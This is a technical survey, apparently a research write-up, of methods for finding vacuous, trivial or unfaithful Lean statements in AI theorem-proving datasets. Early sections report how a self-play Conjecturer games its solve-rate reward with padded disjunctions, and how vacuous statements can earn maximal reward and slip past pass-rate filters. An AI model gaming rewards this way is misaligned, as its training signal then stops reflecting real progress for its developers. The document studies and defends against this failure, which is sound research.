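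In their method, a Conjecturer writes a simpler statement related to each unsolved target, and a Solver makes eight attempts at both. A third model, the Guide, rates the new statement. All three start as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. The Conjecturer's reward is the product of two numbers:

- The solve-rate reward is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeed. It is 0 if no attempt succeeds or if s is among the highest 30% in the batch.
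- The Guide's reward is relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy), or 0 if this is negative. Relevance to the target runs from 0 to 5 and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if there are unnecessary premises and 0 otherwise. A complexity of 3 or 4 makes the whole reward 0.

The best possible statement, with one success in eight attempts and perfect ratings, earns 7/8 × 8 = 7.

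Without the Guide, the share of generated statements whose conclusion was a disjunction ("A or B or C") rose above 80%, compared with less than 10% among the target problems. The average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of a target's. Disjunctions suit the solve-rate reward because they lower the Solver's success rate without adding mathematical content. "A or B or C" follows from A alone, so adding B and C weakens the statement, but the Solver has to find out which part it can prove.

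Bailey and colleagues kept disjunctions near their normal frequency by using the Guide. This result follows partly from the Guide's instructions, which explicitly penalize multiple disjunctions and which they wrote after checking generated problems for flaws. The Guide's effect on the target problems is a more independent test. By extrapolating the training curves, they estimated that the system would eventually solve 67.1% of the targets with the Guide and 65.5% without it. The 1.6-point difference is not much larger than the 1.1-point uncertainty they report for such estimates, although the version with the Guide was ahead throughout training.

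Even without the Guide, self-play clearly outperformed reinforcement learning on the targets alone. An untrained Conjecturer cannot learn to exploit its reward, but it did worse than the one trained without a Guide, because the Solver soon learned to solve the kinds of problem it produced. A Conjecturer that never saw the targets and had no Guide brought no improvement, despite producing many difficult problems. Relevance to the targets therefore seems to have mattered more than avoiding convoluted statements.

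The Guide's instructions do not mention contradictory premises. A vacuous statement with a short conclusion on the right topic could get full marks for relevance and complexity. It would lose at most one point out of eight for redundancy, if the Guide detected that some premises were not needed for the contradiction.

### What pass-rate filters remove

STP, GAR and Self-Guided Self-Play train the prover only on statements that it solves at least once but no more than about half the time. For reinforcement learning, *LongCat-Flash-Prover* excludes only statements with pass rates of exactly 0 or 1. These filters save computing time and remove most statements that are trivial for the current prover. They also remove vacuous statements whose contradiction the prover nearly always finds.

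A pass rate shows how often the prover succeeds, but not how. Suppose a statement is vacuous, has no other route to a proof, and each attempt finds the contradiction with probability q. GAR trains the prover on a statement if between 1 and 8 of its 16 attempts succeed. The chance of this follows from the binomial distribution:

| Probability q of finding the contradiction in one attempt | Chance that the statement passes the filter |
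|---|---|
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 20% | 97% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 90% | less than 0.01% |

A sound theorem is as likely to pass the filter as a statement with a hidden contradiction that the prover solves equally often, so the filter cannot distinguish them. Repetition makes well-hidden contradictions more likely to get through. At q = 1%, a statement that appears in ten rounds has an 80% chance of passing at least once, even if the prover doesn't improve.

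The filter partly limits the habit. Once the prover finds a certain kind of contradiction in well over half its attempts, the filter removes statements with that kind of contradiction, and they no longer reinforce the habit. But as the prover gets better at finding contradictions, it also starts to find some that it used to miss, and the statements containing those then enter the range that the filter keeps.

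A generator that trains alongside the prover can keep supplying new vacuous statements. GAR's fuser is at particular risk of producing them, since combining the conditions of two unrelated problems can easily make them contradictory. There seems to be no published count of the vacuous statements that such generators produce, but the reward formula can give them the highest score. If one attempt in 16 finds the contradiction and none alters the statement, the fuser earns 15/16, the maximum reward.

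## Mechanical tests for contradiction, triviality and unsafe arithmetic

A program can search directly for contradictions in a formal statement, which is useful because a pass rate cannot distinguish a hard theorem from a well-hidden contradiction. Engineers have used such tests in hardware verification since the 1990s, and most of the tests for Lean statements have a counterpart in that field.

### Vacuity in hardware verification

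A model checker is a program that determines whether a system, such as a circuit design, satisfies a specification. Kupferman and Vardi's *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* gives the example specification "every request is eventually followed by a grant". A circuit in which nothing ever sends a request satisfies this specification, so the model checker reports success whether or not the circuit can issue grants.

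Beatty and Bryant called this problem "antecedent failure" in 1994, according to *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010). Beer and colleagues gave it a formal treatment in 1997, under the name vacuity. Ball and Kupferman, in *Vacuity in Testing*, explain the later definitions, which all involve changing the specification and checking the circuit again. Applied to the example, with a request for a witness added, they give four tests:

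- Replace "a grant follows" with false. The specification now requires that there is never a request. If the circuit still passes, it passed the original vacuously.
- Replace "a grant follows" with a variable that can stand for any claim. If the circuit passes whatever the claim is, the original pass was vacuous.
- Replace "a request" with true. The specification now requires grants whether or not there are requests. If the circuit passes, the requests made no difference.
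- Ask for a witness, which is a run of the circuit with a request and a later grant. One such run shows that requests do occur.

For Lean theorems, these become hypothesis rejection, the opaque-conclusion test, a check for unused hypotheses and the search for a satisfying instance. The main difference is that a model checker can decide whether a property holds vacuously, while no algorithm can decide vacuity for every set of Lean hypotheses. Ball and Kupferman note that, for a widely used specification language, detecting vacuity is in the same complexity class as model checking itself.

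Beer and colleagues reported that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. Both statements describe the researchers' own experience with hardware, so the 20% is not an estimate for mathematical datasets. A vacuous theorem in those datasets is also not always a mistake, because some theorems have contradictory hypotheses on purpose. Vacuity checking has since become a standard step after a successful run in commercial model checkers, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026).

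### Replacing the conclusion with False

Hypothesis rejection keeps a theorem's variables and hypotheses, replaces the conclusion with False and gives the result to a prover. If Lean accepts a proof, the hypotheses contradict each other and the original statement is vacuous. If the prover finds no proof, the test is inconclusive.

Xin and colleagues ran this test with their own prover. The statement about an angle θ requires z² = −1 for every complex number z, so the prover derived False by substituting z = 1, and they discarded the statement. Hypothesis rejection and the rating that removed overly simple statements together reduced 869,659 problems to 712,073 statements, a loss of 18%. They don't give separate figures for the two filters, but if each problem yielded one statement, hypothesis rejection removed at most 18% of them.

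The search for a contradiction has to run inside the original file, because the contradiction may come from an axiom in that file, as in the ProverBench item about additive maps.

The test also overlooks premises inside the conclusion. In the appendix example about f(x) = x³ − ax − 1, the only listed hypothesis is the formula for f. The impossible premise, that every x with f(x) ≤ 0 is below −1 or above 1, comes after the colon, so replacing the conclusion removes it:

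```lean
example (a : ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ)
    (h₀ : ∀ x, f x = x ^ 3 - a * x - 1) : False
```

This has no proof, because a = 0 and f(x) = x³ − 1 satisfy h₀. The vacuous statement therefore passes the filter.

A simple repair is to move the premises in front of the colon first, which Lean's tactic `intros` does automatically. The altered theorem then has a short proof:

```lean
example (a : ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ)
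    (h₀ : ∀ x, f x = x ^ 3 - a * x - 1)
    (h₁ : ∀ x, f x ≤ 0 → x ∈ Set.Iio (-1) ∪ Set.Ioi 1) : False := by
  have h := h₁ 0
  norm_num [h₀] at h
```

`Set.Iio (-1)` contains the numbers below −1, and `Set.Ioi 1` contains those above 1. Since f(0) = −1, h₁ implies that 0 is in one of these sets, which is false. Xin and colleagues' published proof for a = 3 substitutes 0, 1 and −1, but substituting 0 would have been enough. The informal problem contains the same impossible premise, so comparing the translation with its source would not have exposed the error.

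`intros` does not move premises out of "there is a k such that", so it would not help with the statement about binomial coefficients, whose misplaced "if" is there. Unlike `intros`, the related tactic `intro` unfolds a conclusion such as aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ and turns the equation into a hypothesis. With a strong prover, the test would then reject Fermat's Last Theorem because it is true. Statements whose conclusion is already False need an exemption, because the altered theorem is the same as the original.

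### Failed searches and stronger provers

When a prover fails to derive False, either the hypotheses are consistent or the prover didn't find the contradiction. Some hypotheses cannot hold even though no Lean proof can refute them. Suppose a theorem assumes that the number n encodes a Lean proof of False. If Lean is consistent, there is no such n. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent Lean can't prove its own consistency, so no search will derive False from this hypothesis.

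Contradictions in datasets are rarely like that, and whether the test finds them depends mostly on the prover. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' vacuity checker uses only `omega` and `simp`. It catches an integer that is both negative and positive, but it would probably miss the contradiction in the statement about θ, because neither tactic looks for a useful value of z to substitute, such as z = 1, which a language model can propose.

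Each time Xin and colleagues retrained the prover, they repeated the whole process, including the filters. Over four rounds, the prover's score on the miniF2F test set rose from 34.0% to 46.3%. Later versions should therefore have found contradictions that earlier ones missed, although the paper doesn't report how many.

More attempts help in the same way. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of finding a given contradiction, 16 attempts all miss it 44% of the time, and 128 attempts all miss it about 0.1% of the time.

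When statements are filtered for a training set, the tester should be at least as strong as the prover that later attempts them. A proof that relies on contradictory hypotheses contains a derivation of False, so a prover that can write it can also prove the altered theorem, whose conclusion is False. If the tester is weaker, some vacuous statements pass the filter, and the stronger prover then proves them, so they enter the training set.

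A strong contradiction test takes a lot of compute, because the prover uses up all its attempts on every statement with consistent hypotheses. A pipeline based on expert iteration can avoid most of the compute spent on unproved statements by running the full search only on statements that already have an accepted proof, since the others don't enter the training set.

### Rerunning a finished proof with a meaningless goal

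Once a proof exists, the VacQ test of Mei and Douglas needs no search, because it only recompiles that proof with an opaque conclusion. For the integer that is both negative and positive, the result looks like this:

```lean
theorem broken_test (VacQ : Prop) (x : ℤ)
    (h1 : x < 0) (h2 : x > 0) : VacQ := by
  exfalso
  omega
```

The proof still compiles. In the form shown here, only contradictory hypotheses can cause this, provided that the proof contains no `sorry` and relies on no extra axioms. VacQ can be any proposition, including False, so the compiled theorem proves that the hypotheses imply False.

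This test originated with entry 7.13.5 of the NIST Digital Library of Mathematical Functions (DLMF), which concerns the zeros of the Fresnel integral in the first quadrant. The Lean version assumes that their real parts increase along a complete list, which is impossible. The conclusion makes two claims about how quickly the errors in the approximations shrink, but a proof can ignore both and derive False from the hypotheses. Of the methods that Mei and Douglas compared, only the opaque-conclusion test flagged the statement.

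This success is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers designed the test to catch a contradiction they had already found by reading the proof.

A negative result shows only that this particular proof depends on its goal. For example, the test would not have flagged a proof of the DLMF entry that derived False separately for each of the two claims.

A contradiction in the hypotheses can also go undetected when the proof doesn't use it. Mei and Douglas added impossible hypotheses to 20 statements, and their vacuity check flagged none of them, although GPT-5.5 flagged all 20 as unfaithful when it judged them directly. The original statements had finished proofs, which remain valid after a hypothesis is added because they don't use it. Rerunning those proofs with VacQ would therefore still have failed to detect the contradictions. Hypothesis rejection suits these cases better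 because it tests the statement and doesn't depend on how an earlier proof worked.

### Values that satisfy every hypothesis

A satisfying instance, which is a choice of values together with a proof that they meet all the hypotheses, proves that a statement is not vacuous. A failed search for a derivation of False from the hypotheses does not prove this.

When a problem asks for an unknown, its answer often provides the instance. The miniF2F problem amc12b_2021_p3 assumes an equation with nested fractions and concludes that x = 3/4. Substituting 3/4 into the equation gives a one-line certificate:

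```lean
example : 2 + 1 / (1 + 1 / (2 + 2 / (3 + (3 / 4 : ℝ)))) = 144 / 53 := by
  norm_num
```

In the faulty version of mathd_algebra_275, the hypothesis reduces to 1 = 1/5, so no value of x satisfies it. A script that tried the expected solution would have failed and flagged the item.

A failed search for an instance does not prove that the hypotheses are contradictory, because values that satisfy them may be hard to find or verify. For example, an instance of the corrected hypotheses of DLMF 7.13.5 is a complete list of certain zeros of the Fresnel integral. Proving that the list meets the hypotheses requires showing that there are infinitely many of these zeros, which is a substantial theorem.

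A successful search can also mislead if it finds only an extreme case, such as n = 0 for the cyclic sequence, so it is better to search for an instance of ordinary size, say n at least 3.

Hypothesis rejection and the search for an instance both use the same altered theorem, which replaces the original conclusion with False. A proof of the altered theorem shows that the original is vacuous, while a counterexample is an instance that satisfies the hypotheses. A dataset builder can therefore run a prover and a counterexample finder in parallel and stop when either succeeds.

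Proof assistants have had counterexample finders for years. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention two for Isabelle. Nitpick translates a statement into a form that a logic solver can search for small counterexamples, and Quickcheck tests it on random values. Lean's more elaborate types make such tools harder to build, but one called Chako connects Lean to an existing model finder.

Their own checker tries small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10, to find a case where the hypotheses hold and the conclusion fails. Each counterexample it finds also proves that the statement is not vacuous. With a small change, it could report the first values that satisfy the hypotheses, whether or not the conclusion holds.

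An instance can expose a false statement as well. Mei and Douglas describe a graduate-level problem about a function f that is differentiable on a region containing the closed unit disk, with f(0) ≠ 0. It claims that there is one constant C such that, for every m and every z in the disk,

|1 − (the terms of f's Taylor series up to zᵐ, divided by f(0))| ≤ C|z|ᵐ⁺¹.

The function eᶻ satisfies both hypotheses. For m = 1 the left side is |1 − (1 + z)| = |z|, so the claim becomes |z| ≤ C|z|². This requires C ≥ 1/|z| for nonzero z, which no constant satisfies as z approaches 0. The Lean statement was a faithful translation of a false problem. A numerical check found this counterexample, but all the language-model judges had accepted the statement.

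Numerical checks compute both sides of a formula at sample points, so they suit identities between functions but can miss isolated exceptions. Mei and Douglas took 100 faulty statements from the DLMF project's log of corrections. Numerical or vacuity checks had found the errors in 76 of them, but Mei and Douglas don't report how many each type of check found.

### Proving that the arithmetic is safe

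To find unsafe arithmetic, a program lists every subtraction of natural numbers, every division and every function with a restricted domain. For each one, it writes down the condition that makes it safe, such as b ≤ a for a − b. A text search could check whether the hypotheses state these conditions, but it would miss any that the hypotheses imply without stating.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore have Lean try to prove each guard with three tactics. `assumption` checks whether the guard is already a hypothesis, `simp` simplifies it and `omega` tries linear arithmetic. For example, if a theorem with a − b in its conclusion assumes b < a, the checker has to prove:

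```lean
example (a b : ℕ) (h : b < a) : b ≤ a := by omega
```

If any of the three tactics proves the guard, the subtraction has its ordinary value whenever the hypotheses hold, and the checker issues no warning. Otherwise, it issues one. The tactics prove about 60% of valid guards, so about 40% of operations with a valid guard still produce a false warning.

These tactics can't prove some true guards. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) tells its language-model judge not to object to a subtraction that the problem's own conditions make exact, and gives an example with an odd n. If the expression is n² − 1, the guard is 1 ≤ n², which holds because an odd natural number is at least 1. But `omega` treats n² as an unrelated unknown, so it can't use the fact that n is odd. Other guards are part of a variable's type, such as a type of positive real numbers, but the checker treats the variable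 as an ordinary real number.

To reduce such false alarms, Ammanamanchi and colleagues show each warning and the surrounding code to a language model. With GPT-5.2, the warnings for ProverBench fell from 427 to 277:

| Type of warning | Before filtering | After filtering | In the audit's overall count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division by zero | 187 | 142 | 81 |
| Natural-number subtraction | 89 | 52 | 7 |
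| Functions outside their domain | 151 | 83 | 19 |
| Total | 427 | 277 | 107 |

The last column gives the same three types of warning from the audit of all 13 benchmark versions. These numbers are much lower than even the counts after filtering, possibly because the checker versions differed. The 35% reduction is therefore more informative than the totals.

The paper also reports that the filter kept every known true warning, which is hard to reconcile with its own test on 55 hand-labelled warnings from ProverBench. GPT-5.2 wrongly dismissed 7 of the 42 warnings about truly unguarded operations and kept 3 of the 13 false alarms. It was right on 45 of the 55 (82%), but a filter that kept every warning would have been right on 42 (76%). If a dataset can lose some good statements, it may be safer to ignore the filter and repair or discard every flagged statement.

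A correct warning about a missing guard does not prove that a statement is wrong. For example, (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c is true in Lean without a guard for c. Checking for guards also misses operations that stay inside their domain but round, such as the faulty exponent 1/4 in mathd_algebra_275, whose divisor is non-zero. Ammanamanchi and colleagues use a separate rule for such cases, which warns when a whole-number division of numerals isn't exact.

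### Tactic lists and unused variables

The simplest test for triviality runs a fixed list of tactics on the original theorem. If they all fail, a longer list or a later version of Lean might still prove the theorem automatically.

Mei and Douglas check for vacuity with the tactics `simp` and `rfl`, the second of which proves equations whose two sides agree by definition. The check flagged 39 statements in three outside collections. Two of the collections had no finished proofs to rerun, so their flags come from the tactics alone. The collections already labelled 13 of the 39 statements as incorrect, and expert review found defects in another 5. The other 21 were false alarms, such as routine facts and identities that hold by definition.

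A second run can separate these cases. If the same tactics prove the theorem with its conclusion replaced by False, the original is vacuous. If they don't, the program can replace the problem's functions with arbitrary ones and try again. The tactics still prove the statement about binomial coefficients after this change, but they fail on a sound, easy statement such as 2⁶ + 6² = 100 when an arbitrary function replaces the powers.

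A check for unused variables needs no proof. It reports any variable that a statement introduces but never mentions again. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give the example of an olympiad problem whose translation declares a natural number n and then, without using n, states that 100 is the least element of some set. The unused variable may be harmless, or the translator may have lost a condition on it. The check doesn't catch the opposite error, in which a variable appears in the conclusion but has lost its definition, as u has in the ProverBench problem about x² + y² − 1 = 4xy.

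Unused *hypotheses* are more informative, but finding them requires a finished proof. In the weakened exercise about groups with 56 elements, a proof that chooses p = 1 never uses the number 56. Since the exercise is about that number, this strongly suggests that the conclusion is missing something.

However, default values can make a correct hypothesis look unnecessary. The DLMF states that Γ(s)Γ(1 − s) = π/sin(πs) for every s that isn't an integer, where Γ is the gamma function. The Lean version by Mei and Douglas includes this condition as `_hs`, with an underscore that usually marks something unused in Lean. When s is an integer, one of the two gamma values is undefined in ordinary mathematics but 0 in Lean. The right side is π/0, which is also 0 in Lean. The identity therefore holds in Lean without the condition, which is included only to match the source.

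### An order for the tests

The cost of the tests and the way they depend on each other suggest this order:

1. Compile the statement with automatic variable declarations switched off. Then look for unused variables and for text patterns such as the conclusion `True`. None of this requires a proof search.
2. Move the premises in front of the colon, replace the conclusion with False, and run a few cheap tactics alongside a search for satisfying values. Discard the statement if the tactics succeed, unless the contradiction is intended.
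3. Check the guards of the remaining statements, and repair or discard those with warnings.
4. Run the tactic list on the original theorem. Whether to keep an easy statement depends on what the dataset is for.
5. After the prover has attempted the statements, rerun each accepted proof with an opaque conclusion and look for unused hypotheses. If a proved statement still has no satisfying instance, have the same prover attempt False with as many attempts as it had for the original.

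The search for contradictions has to run before the guard checks because contradictory hypotheses imply every guard. For example, if someone adds the impossible guard 12t ≤ t² to the problem about day t, the guard checker finds it with `assumption` and gives no warning, although the statement is now vacuous.

Some contradictions will pass every test, particularly those that are hard to derive and occur in statements that can also be proved without them. They do less harm than easily derived contradictions, because a prover can only use a contradiction it finds.

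Weakened statements are a much larger gap. The old miniF2F version of amc12_2000_p12 would pass every test, even though it gives only an upper bound where the problem asks for a maximum. The values a = m = c = 4 satisfy its hypothesis that the three numbers add up to 12, so the statement isn't vacuous. It uses every variable and contains no subtraction or division. Its proof needs the hypothesis and takes more than linear arithmetic.

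The tests can't detect translation errors because none of them uses the informal problem. *Lean-GAP* acknowledges this limitation of its eleven text patterns. A translation can match none of them and still name the wrong group or reverse the order of two quantifiers. Finding these errors requires comparing the Lean statement with its source.

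## Judging by language model whether a statement says what was meant

The old version of amc12_2000_p12 states only that a value is at most 112, but the contest problem asks for the maximum. The same code would be a faithful translation of a problem that asked only for this bound, so no test of the code alone can find the fault. Finding it requires comparing the code with the informal problem, and in a dataset of a million statements a language model usually does this.

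### Judges with a list of error types

The most direct method is to give a model both versions and ask whether they mean the same thing. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ask about one of six types of error at a time. Each prompt defines the type and includes three examples: one statement with this error, one with a different error and one that is correct. The judge answers yes or no with a brief explanation, and can flag the case for human review.

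The test covered 92 problems from four benchmarks, with 552 answers per judge. The problems came from sources where the right answer was already known, such as community bug reports and corrected versions, so they are not a random sample. Recall is the share of real errors that the judge reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Cost |
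|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning | 0.30 | 0.87 | 68.1% | $13.71 |
| Gemini Flash with extended reasoning | 0.30 | 0.85 | 65.2% | $8.38 |
| GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning | 0.24 | 0.91 | 54.6% | $6.86 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.28 | 0.80 | 64.3% | $0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.23 | 0.87 | 51.5% | $3.49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 39.1% | $2.03 |

The judges miss few errors, but at least seven in ten of the errors they report are not real. The figures imply that only about 15% of cases contained an error, so a judge that always answered "no error" would have been more accurate than any of these.

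The scoring probably understates a judge's precision for filtering a dataset, which only requires knowing whether a statement has any fault. A real fault reported under a neighbouring type counts as a false alarm, and the borders between types are unclear even in the prompts. The prompts list truncated subtraction in 7ᵏ − 3ⁿ as a domain mismatch but rounded division in 1/2 < n/9 as a definition mismatch, although their definition of a domain mismatch covers both.

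The next table gives F1 by type of error, with extended reasoning. F1 combines precision and recall and is high only if both are.

| Error type | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong definition | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Missing, extra or incorrect condition | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Quantifiers or indices | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Wrong number system or type | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
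| Fault in the informal problem | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Other translation errors | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The last row includes contradictory premises and missing parts of the conclusion, which are typical causes of vacuous and weakened statements. Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Flash do worst on this row, and it is GPT-5.2's second-worst, after faults in the informal problem.

Another option is to train a model for the task. *FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorted translation errors into 28 types and used Claude Sonnet 4 to insert them into statements assumed to be faithful. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the results reached an F1 of 0.88 for its verdicts. *FormalRx* excluded miniF2F and ProofNet from its starting material because of known errors, but included ProverBench and CombiBench, which also have known errors. The model may therefore have learned to accept some defective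 statements.

### Back-translation and similarity scores

In back-translation, one model translates the Lean statement into ordinary language without seeing the original problem, and then a model or program compares the translation with the original. This avoids comparing mathematics with code, since both texts are informal.

Wang, Huang and colleagues point out that back-translation can hide an error. In mathd_algebra_275, a model that reads `(11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)` as "the fourth root of 11" reproduces the original problem, so the back-translation doesn't show that the exponent was rounded. The contradictory statement about Fresnel zeros, DLMF 7.13.5, also passed back-translation.

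A similarity score takes even less computation. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, and a program measures how close the two lists are. Pairs that score below some threshold count as misaligned. In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu included such a score in an audit of published proofs. They checked 635 proofs of miniF2F problems, 438 by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 by Kimina-Prover-72B. All of them passed when the audit allowed proofs to rely on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. When it allowed only the kernel, 11 of Kimina's proofs failed because they use `native_decide`. Yet the similarity score flagged 15.2% of DeepSeek's items from the test half as misaligned.

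Yang and colleagues note that the share of items flagged, 15.2%, is within 1.2 percentage points of the rate that experts found in *ReForm*. The match is weak support for the score, because the choice of threshold determines how many items it flags. Flagging the same share at random would match the experts' rate equally well but find only about 15% of the faulty items.

Embeddings mostly capture topic and wording. Comparing them can reveal that a Lean statement is paired with the wrong problem, but "the maximum is 112" and "the value is at most 112" have almost the same embedding. A faithful translation may also get a low similarity score if it replaces the problem's wording with Mathlib's own terms. These scores can help decide which statements to read first, but they are too unreliable for deciding which to discard.

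### Test claims that a faithful statement should settle

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, test a translation by its consequences:

1. A language model reads the informal statement and writes claims that should follow from it and claims that should not.
2. Another model translates the claims into Lean, and a program drops those that don't compile.
3. Lean's tactics get 30 seconds per claim to settle whether the translated statement implies it. The full method also uses claims that should imply the statement.
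4. The score is the weighted share of claims with the expected result. Scores of at least 0.93 mean acceptance, scores below 0.78 mean rejection, and a person reviews the rest.

To get useful claims, a program first alters the informal statement, such as by swapping two quantifiers or dropping a hypothesis. The model then looks for claims that distinguish the altered version from the original.

This works well for statements that are too strong. For example, a function continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous there. A translation of this theorem that omits "closed" implies that 1/x is uniformly continuous on the open interval (0, 1). That is false, so the translation must be wrong.

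Weakened statements are harder. The extreme value theorem states that a continuous function f on a non-empty compact set K has a maximum, but a translator could swap the quantifiers:

```lean
∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x   -- the theorem
∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x   -- true for any f: choose x = y
```

One claim that should follow is that every continuous function on [0, 1] is bounded above. The trivial version also implies this claim, because both are theorems and any two theorems imply each other. Mohammad and Sheikh define faithfulness as provable equivalence, so the trivial version is faithful by their definition. Their method can flag it only if the tactics fail to find a proof in time and the score counts that failure as a mismatch. Faithful statements can be flagged for the same reason, and on real translations, incomplete searches caused 63% of the false alarms.

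The method nevertheless did well on DriftBench, a collection that Mohammad and Sheikh built for this purpose. They give its size as 2,183 pairs, although their table adds up to 2,132, of which 932 are faithful. Fixed rules inserted errors into the others. With each method set to flag about 3% of the faithful statements wrongly, these were the detection rates:

| Method | Errors detected |
|---|---|
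| Test claims | 89.6% |
| Language-model judge | 63.3% |
| Back-translation | 58.9% |
| Flagging statements that the tactics can't prove | 41.2% |

The comparison favours test claims, because the program that guides them makes the same kinds of alteration as the rules that created the errors. In a fairer test, Mohammad and Sheikh used 384 real translations labelled by two experts and measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa with the experts was 0.77 for test claims and 0.58 for the language-model judge, compared with 0.81 between the two experts. Test claims cost 13 times as much as the judge, or four times as much with a smarter choice of claims.

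Mohammad and Sheikh misclassify one of the misses. The source states that a group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective, and the translation replaced groups with monoids, which need not have inverses. The monoid version is false, so a test claim could expose it. The map (a, b) ↦ a + b on pairs of natural numbers sends only (0, 0) to 0, but sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1. Mohammad and Sheikh call the change a difference of convention that no test claim can detect, and they rely on a separate check of the types in the Lean code to flag it.

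### How much a rejection means

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on translating 227 statements from four university textbooks. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro each gave every translation that compiled a grade from 0 to 10, and the study accepted a translation only if both grades were at least 9. The most successful system was an agent that could search Mathlib and read compiler messages. Its code compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but the study accepted only 57.7%.

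Three people then read all 67 of the agent's translations that the judges had rejected, and the majority found 54 of them unfaithful. Another reviewer checked 70 of the 131 accepted translations and confirmed that 67 were faithful. If the same proportion holds for the rest, the judges caught about 90% of the unfaithful translations and rejected about 9% of the faithful ones.

A separate audit used 60 randomly chosen statements translated by Harmonic's Aristotle. The judges' verdicts matched the human majority in 54 of 59 cases, but the 59 include six translations that did not compile and so needed no judge. Among the other 53, reviewers found only six unfaithful translations, and the judges had accepted two of them.

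The second judge added little, since Gemini accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. *FormalScience* (2026) found a similar pattern in about 6,000 pairs of verdicts by GPT-4.1-mini and a smaller model. For the two strongest translators, over 95% of the disagreements were cases that GPT-4.1-mini accepted and the smaller model rejected. Requiring every judge on a panel to accept a translation is therefore about as strict as using the strictest judge alone.

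How much a rejection means also depends on the translator. Suppose a judge rejects a share f of faithful translations and accepts a share m of unfaithful ones. If a share e of all translations is unfaithful, then the share of rejections that are real errors is

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

When f = m = 0.1, 79% of rejections are correct if 30% of the translations are unfaithful, but only 8% are correct if 1% are unfaithful. Zhang and colleagues saw such a drop when GPT-5.2 judged translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of the translations, but a review by Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found real errors in only 4 of those. Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work, but some of the evidence doesn't depend on a reviewer, since GPT-5.2 gave two identical translations grades of 10 and 2.

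### Telling the judge about default values

In one textbook exercise, the reader must show that a non-empty set G of real n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix is a counterexample to the translated statement. GPT-5.2 graded this translation 6 and Gemini graded it 10.

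*Seed-Prover 1.5* gives its lemma judge a catalogue of default values for such cases. The judge may consult the rest of the proof plan only for definitions. It tries to prove or refute the lemma, then checks for zero denominators, natural-number subtraction, and sums or integrals without a convergence hypothesis. A model with another prompt rates the whole plan and rejects it if any lemma is false, circular or trivial. A lemma doesn't count as trivial just because a single tactic proves it. Like the Guide in self-play, the lemma judge has no original problem to compare the lemma with, so it tests whether the lemma is provable, not whether it is a faithful translation.

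The catalogue has other errors besides the one about logarithms. It gives the extended cardinality of an infinite set as 0, but Mathlib's `Set.encard` returns infinity, while `Set.ncard` returns 0. The judge's prompt also describes "the derivative of log x is 1/x" as unprovable without a condition such as x ≠ 0. Mathlib proves it for every real x, including x = 0, where both sides are 0.

*Seed-Prover 1.5* does not measure how much the catalogue helps. In a related experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, the Mathlib definitions behind each of 74 rejected translations. Human reviewers had found 16 of the 74 faithful, and GPT-5.2 accepted the same 8 of those 16 with and without the definitions.

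### The costs of strict and lenient judges

Mohammad and Sheikh found that 19.4% of one translator's statements were unfaithful. At the DriftBench rates, a language-model judge filtering 1,000 such statements would remove 123 of the 194 unfaithful ones, along with 24 faithful ones. The 71 unfaithful statements it missed would make up 8% of the remainder. Filtering with test claims would leave 20 unfaithful statements, or 2.5%. Expert iteration then keeps the degenerate statements among the unfaithful ones that remain.

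A judge's leniency matters more when a translator writes several candidates per problem. If the judge accepts 10% of unfaithful statements and its mistakes are independent, at least one of eight unfaithful candidates passes 57% of the time.

Losing 24 sound statements in 1,000 matters little when informal problems are plentiful, but the losses are skewed toward unusual formulations. In Zhang and colleagues' review of the newer models, 20 of the 50 rejections without a translation error concerned equivalent statements written in an unusual way. For example, GPT-5.2 gave a score of 6 to a correct description of the orthogonal matrices, partly because it used AᵀA instead of AAᵀ on one side of an equation. A dataset filtered this way would teach a prover mostly familiar formulations. In a benchmark of a few hundred problems, each loss matters, so a person should read the rejected statements.

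At the prices in the 92-problem test, judging all 1.64 million statements in Goedel-Pset-v1 would cost about $8,600 with the cheapest judge and about $244,000 with the most accurate one. It would make sense to run a cheap judge on every statement and an expensive one only on those that a prover has proved.

The translator's existing log can help identify statements that may not say what was meant. Compiler messages help an agent produce code that compiles, but the repairs can change the statement's meaning. Among runs with such messages, the judges in the 227-statement study accepted 83% of those that took one or two steps and 11.5% of those that took 19 or more.

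### What human reviewers add

People can consult the source, work out what an exercise is for and decide whether an unusual formulation is acceptable. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using language models only to choose what people should read.

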